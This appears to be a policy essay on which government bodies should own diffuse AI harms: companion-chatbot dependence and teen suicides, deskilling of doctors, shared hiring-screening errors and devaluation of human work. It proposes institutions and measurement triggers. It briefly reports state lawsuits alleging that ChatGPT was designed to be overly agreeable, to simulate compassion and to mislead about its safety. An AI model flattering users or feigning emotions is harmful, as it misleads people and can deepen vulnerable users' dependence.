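In 1966, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. He wrote a book warning against giving computers such roles, but few people could use such a program, so regulators had little to do.

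Companion apps such as Replika later sold this kind of attachment to the public. In 2022, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues studied Replika users' posts on Reddit and described people who felt obliged to look after the chatbot's feelings, sometimes to the detriment of their own mental health. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop using Italians' data, partly because the app didn't check users' ages. The authority later fined the company €5 million (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

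Lawsuits followed in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. According to Mills, companies that make companion chatbots have settled five wrongful-death cases. The settlements do not establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

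In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The FTC can demand such information even from companies it doesn't suspect of breaking any rule.

California's governor signed SB 243 the following month. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind that user every three hours to take a break (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Other states followed, and *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve with such laws by September 2026.

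| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first law, California's SB 243 and Hawaii's law | In force | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI; refer suicidal users to help |
| China's national rules | In force since July 15, 2026 | Remind users after two hours; step in at signs of dependence or crisis |
| Laws in nine other states | Take effect in 2027 | As in the first row, with extra protection for minors in all but Rhode Island |
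| New York's second law | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Keep a dozen "unsafe" features away from minors, such as claims to have emotions |
| California's Adam's Law | Most duties start on July 1, 2027 | Check ages or protect everyone; assess risks to children before release; commission independent audits |

The details of the Chinese rules come from *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (Xinhua, 2026), and those of New York's second law come from *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

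Many young people use chatbots in this way. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the survey can't show whether AI made them lonely or lonely people turned to AI. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few had replaced people altogether. In a more worrying Chinese survey of more than 8,500 minors, more than 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI, according to Xinhua.

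In New York, this harm now has an almost full regulatory owner. The attorney general will be able to sue companies over the banned features, and voters can remove an attorney general who neglects the job. It is less certain that the office has the competence to do it, because testing a chatbot takes technical staff. California partly avoids that problem by making companies commission audits.

But these laws may miss much of the loneliness that chatbots cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person, and were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI. Yet 84% of participants mostly used AI for productivity rather than for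 company, and without it they asked other people for help.

This is only one experiment, and participants could have been influenced by knowing which group they were in. If the result holds up, a student who asks ChatGPT about homework may miss a conversation with a classmate, and a reminder that ChatGPT isn't human won't restore it. China's rules exclude AI for work and education. California's definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, but the state's requirements concern crises, sexual content and manipulative design. So nobody is responsible for addressing the gradual loss of everyday contact, even though regulators cover the more dramatic harm from the same products.

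### What made action possible

The families in these lawsuits could describe a particular child and knew which company had made the chatbot. California's second law carries Adam Raine's first name. Several authorities could also act under existing laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and misled people about its safety. OpenAI points to its parental controls and break reminders.

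One case can't show which of these features mattered most. Research alone was evidently not enough, since Weizenbaum's warning was nearly fifty years old when Italy acted. Named victims may not be necessary, because Italy acted before any of the American lawsuits.

The campaign against social media also helped. States had already learned to use consumer protection law against technology companies, and the suits against OpenAI came after Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's governor signed the new chatbot rules alongside limits on teenagers' social media. Protecting children also appeals to both parties. Seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI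 have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), while Democrats govern California and New York.

Most of the unowned harms lack at least two of these features:

| Harm | Victims who can show an injury | A clear product | An agency with usable powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared errors in hiring | Some, if vendors open their records | Yes | Partly |
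| Doctors' loss of skill | Hardly any | Yes | Partly |
| Loss of first jobs | No | No | No |
| Devaluation of human effort | People with lower fees, but no legal claim | No | No |
| Writing and ideas that grow alike | No | Yes | No |
| Political power gained through AI | No | Partly | Hardly |
| Overload across institutions | Yes, the institutions | No | Only one institution at a time |

Shared errors in hiring come closest to the chatbot case. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its software had rejected him more than 100 times. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join part of the case. But Mobley's claim is about discrimination, so it doesn't cover lawful mistakes.

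### Whom experts hold responsible

Where no victim can force the issue, governments need another way to decide who should act. Saeri and colleagues asked the experts in their survey to rate seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible) for each risk. They defined responsibility by three tests:

- **Obligation:** how far the actor should take the lead in addressing the risk.
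- **Capability:** how far it has the necessary skills and resources.
- **Causal influence:** how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

Developers of general-purpose AI received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies, rated together, did so for most. Members of the public affected by AI received only 2 or 3, although experts considered them and AI users the most exposed. Saeri and colleagues point out that this gap between exposure and responsibility is normal in other industries. Passengers are the most exposed to a plane crash, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. But aviation has binding standards and liability to make the responsible people act, and AI mostly doesn't yet.

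The ratings are less helpful for choosing an owner, because experts gave a single score for all three tests. An AI developer that pushes wages down and a labour ministry that can only fund training could both receive a 4. The survey also treated all public bodies as one actor, so it can't help a government choose between its health and labour departments. Saeri and colleagues observe that experts' disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values, such as how much blame a distant contributor deserves, so more data wouldn't settle all of them.

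Applying the tests separately is more useful. Whoever holds the data can measure the harm, whoever has legal power can act on it, and companies that contribute to it can have a duty to cooperate. Saeri and colleagues come close to this when they argue that developers' safety teams can't resolve concentrated power and inequality, which call for competition policy and labour protections.

### Institutions that could take charge

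Governments have at least five ways to create an owner, and each already exists in some form.

| Option | Powers | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend an existing agency's mandate | The agency's own inspections, licences or fines | The FTC and chatbots | It may lack technical staff and sees only its own field |
| Name a lead department | Planning and coordination | The UK National Risk Register | The department gains no new legal power |
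| Create a coordinating council | Shared data, recommendations and perhaps a few direct powers | The US Financial Stability Oversight Council | Members may protect their own territory |
| Create an AI agency | Testing, information requests and fines for developers | The European Commission's AI Office | It knows more about models than about wages or medicine |
| Make companies assess systemic risk | Mandatory assessments and audits, backed by fines | The EU's Digital Services Act | Each company sees only its own part of the harm |

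Extending a mandate is usually the fastest way to assign these harms. A year after its chatbot inquiry, the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over wider risks (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). It then issued subpoenas over safety incidents in October 2026 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). But the FTC's mandate here is to protect consumers, and a graduate who can't get hired is not the AI company's customer.

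Naming a lead department costs little and suits a harm that several bodies could each ignore. The British government makes one department responsible for planning for each risk in its National Risk Register. If it did the same for the loss of medical skill, Parliament would at least know which minister to question. Licensing bodies and hospitals would keep their own powers, and a busy department might still leave slow harms until last. The Register mostly covers emergencies such as floods and pandemics, so slow harms fit better in the government's separate 2025 analysis of chronic risks.

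A council for AI, similar to the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, could check whether separate harms make one another worse, but it would probably have to rely on its members' powers more than its own. Congress created the financial council in 2010 to bring together the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and other regulators. It can recommend rules to them and, with a two-thirds vote, place a large non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It did so with four companies, but MetLife persuaded a court to overturn the decision on it in 2016, and the council had released the other three by October 2018.

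A dedicated agency makes more sense for harms that start in the models, such as collusion between AI agents, because its staff could test models from several companies together. It would be poorly suited to handling the loss of first jobs, since it would have to ask the labour ministry to fund an apprenticeship or change a tax.

Legal duties on companies can give public bodies the information they lack. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to repeat their risk assessments at least once a year, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. A similar duty for AI companies wouldn't be a new idea. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 measures from 13 frameworks, and its categories include assessing AI's effects on employment, power and culture, and monitoring those effects after release.

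Each company can truthfully report that its own share of a fall in entry-level hiring is small, so someone has to add the reports together. Duties placed on companies therefore work best alongside a public body that is already responsible for addressing the harm.

### Harms that nobody can measure yet

Assigning a harm to a regulator achieves little if the regulator can't tell whether the harm is getting worse. Harms that still lack an agreed measure, such as lost autonomy and overload across institutions, therefore need research funding first, preferably for data collected the same way every year.

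Some of this would be fairly cheap. Conferences, courts and software projects could each report how many submissions they receive, how many hours they spend checking them, and how many turn out to be worthless. A research funder could pay a university to combine the figures, which would show whether a cap on submissions at one conference had only moved the load to others.

Dependence on AI suppliers is also easier to measure than political power as a whole. A government could publish which supplier each ministry uses and how long a switch would take, then test the estimate by running a service without AI for a day. European banks already have to plan how they would leave a critical technology supplier. A ministry that needs two years to replace a supplier is in a weaker position to regulate it than one that needs two weeks. Long switching times would help identify which ministries to check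 for supplier influence, though they wouldn't prove that a supplier had influenced a decision.

To study autonomy, researchers could repeat Zhao and colleagues' design, asking some people to stop using AI for advice and then comparing how they make decisions, how confident they feel, and whether they would choose to go back. Such studies need volunteers more than access to a company's models. Studies of whole populations need company data, and economists currently depend on what Anthropic chooses to publish. A legal right to access that data, like the one in the Digital Services Act, would make this research less dependent on companies' decisions.

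### Three harms with possible owners

Three examples show how an assignment could work in the United States. They differ in how much of the necessary power already exists.

| | Doctors' loss of skill | Shared errors in hiring | Devaluation of human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | Medical societies | Screening vendors and an outside auditor | The Bureau of Labor Statistics and research funders |
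| Who acts | The FDA for mammograms, Medicare's administrators elsewhere | The FTC or a state agency | The Department of Labor and bodies that fund the profession |
| With what power | Certification and conditions of payment | Rules on reports about applicants, plus a new right to a second assessment | Income support, retraining and grants |
| What triggers action | A lasting fall in results without AI | Suitable people among those whom every employer rejected | Pay or recruitment that falls faster than in similar occupations |

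**Loss of skill** is the easiest to assign, because federal law already regulates how much practice some doctors get. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, the FDA oversees clinics that take mammograms, and the doctors who interpret them generally have to read at least 960 every two years. The FDA could amend its rules to make doctors record their own reading of some of these images before they see the AI software's marks. Patients would lose nothing, since the doctor would still see the marks afterwards. Doctors in Britain's breast screening programme already test themselves on sets of difficult past cases, so measuring skill across a profession is practical.

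Testing is harder in colonoscopy, because the software marks growths during the examination and researchers can test a doctor without it only by switching it off. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate as large as the one in the Polish study, from 28.4% to 22.4%, they would need about 820 examinations without AI in each period. A doctor who performs 500 examinations a year and switches the software off for one in 20 would contribute only 25. About 33 doctors would have to pool a year's results, and more if their detection rates differ a lot. A medical society could organise this more easily than a hospital.

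If the pooled rate fell by a fifth and remained lower after adjustment for patients and workload, Medicare's administrators could add regular practice without AI to the conditions hospitals must meet to receive its payments. The main drawback is that some patients would be examined without software that might have helped them. If trials show that the software saves many lives, doctors should practise on recordings or simulators instead.

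**Shared errors in hiring** need a new right as well as someone responsible for them. A vendor that screens applicants for many employers can count how many people all of them rejected, but not how many of those people were suitable. If the vendor counted 5,000, an auditor could pick 200 at random and have recruiters interview them without seeing their scores. If the recruiters considered 40 of them suitable, that would suggest the software had wrongly rejected about 1,000 people, or 20% of the 5,000, with a margin of error from about 14% to 26%. The auditor should also run the 200 through a competitor's software, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

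The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could act if the excluded people came disproportionately from one protected group. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects. Another route is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which the FTC helps enforce and which gives people a right to see and dispute certain reports that outside companies sell to employers. Whether an AI score counts as such a report is contested, and applicants sued the hiring software company Eightfold over this question in January 2026.

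Even if it does count, the right to dispute a report mainly helps people correct false facts. It does little for someone whose unusual career the software records accurately but underrates. To help that person, Congress or a state would have to add a right to a second assessment by a different method. This right could apply whenever an audit found that more than, say, 10% of applicants rejected by every employer they applied to were suitable. Employers would have to pay for some extra interviews, but might find good staff their competitors had overlooked.

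**Devaluation of human effort** is the hardest of these harms to assign, because cheaper work benefits buyers and nobody has done anything wrong. The same is true of job losses from imports, for which the United States had a programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance. Groups of workers could ask the Department of Labor to certify that imports had contributed to their job losses, and then get retraining. Some workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could also receive half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay dropped from $60,000 to $40,000 would have reached that limit after a year.

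A version for AI could start with a petition from workers in an occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and pay by occupation, so the Department of Labor could check whether pay in that occupation had fallen for two years relative to pay for similar work. The department would then have to judge whether AI was a likely cause, which even economists with detailed payroll data find difficult. The programme would also have to cover self-employed people, since many translators and musicians are freelancers. And it would need steadier political support than its predecessor had, which stopped certifying new groups in July 2022 after Congress let its authority lapse.

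Money doesn't restore the sense that a skill is worth having. Research funders could add yearly questions about motivation to surveys of the professions they support, and follow the same people over time to see who leaves. If many mathematicians left, the National Science Foundation could pay for more teaching, explanation and collaborative work. Funders would then be responsible for studying the harm and helping the people affected. No regulator would have a duty to keep skills valuable, and probably none should, because it could do so only by keeping useful tools off the market.

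### Objections to new owners

Some critics would say that general law already covers these harms. That objection is stronger against new statutes, such as the chatbot laws, than against assigning the harms to new owners. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills in 2026 and describes the result as increasingly fragmented. If the eight states win their case against OpenAI under ordinary consumer law, some of the special rules may prove unnecessary. The assignment for lost skill, however, relies almost entirely on existing powers and only gives somebody the task of using them. For shared errors in hiring, a new right is needed where general law does not apply.

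Taking on moderate harms could lead governments to neglect catastrophic risks, depending on who does the work. Giving it to mammography inspectors and labour statisticians would not take anyone away from testing models for dangerous capabilities. But governments have few people who can test the most advanced models, and moving them to wage statistics would be a mistake. Legislators' time is also limited, though the same legal measure can address both kinds of risk. The states' suits against OpenAI are mainly about harm to users, but according to Xinhua, some of their demands would restrict self-improving AI unless the company shows that it is aligned with human values.

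The strongest objection is that governments would be acting too early. The evidence that doctors lose skill is mixed, and a rule based on it could be wrong. Early rules can also be vague or excessive. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that New York's second chatbot law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In China, large platforms including Doubao and Qwen suspended their AI agent features around the time the rules took effect, so some users may have lost services that did them no harm. California's first law has been in force for less than a year, and there is little evidence yet on whether it protects anyone.

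Triggers largely resolve this objection, because nothing happens to hospitals or vendors unless the measurements reveal a problem. But measurement has to start before every hospital uses the software and the doctors who trained without it have retired. After that, nobody will be able to find out how well those doctors performed. The trigger also has to be more sensitive where recovery is slow. A vendor can reassess a rejected applicant within weeks, while a profession that has lost a skill may need years to train people who can teach it again.
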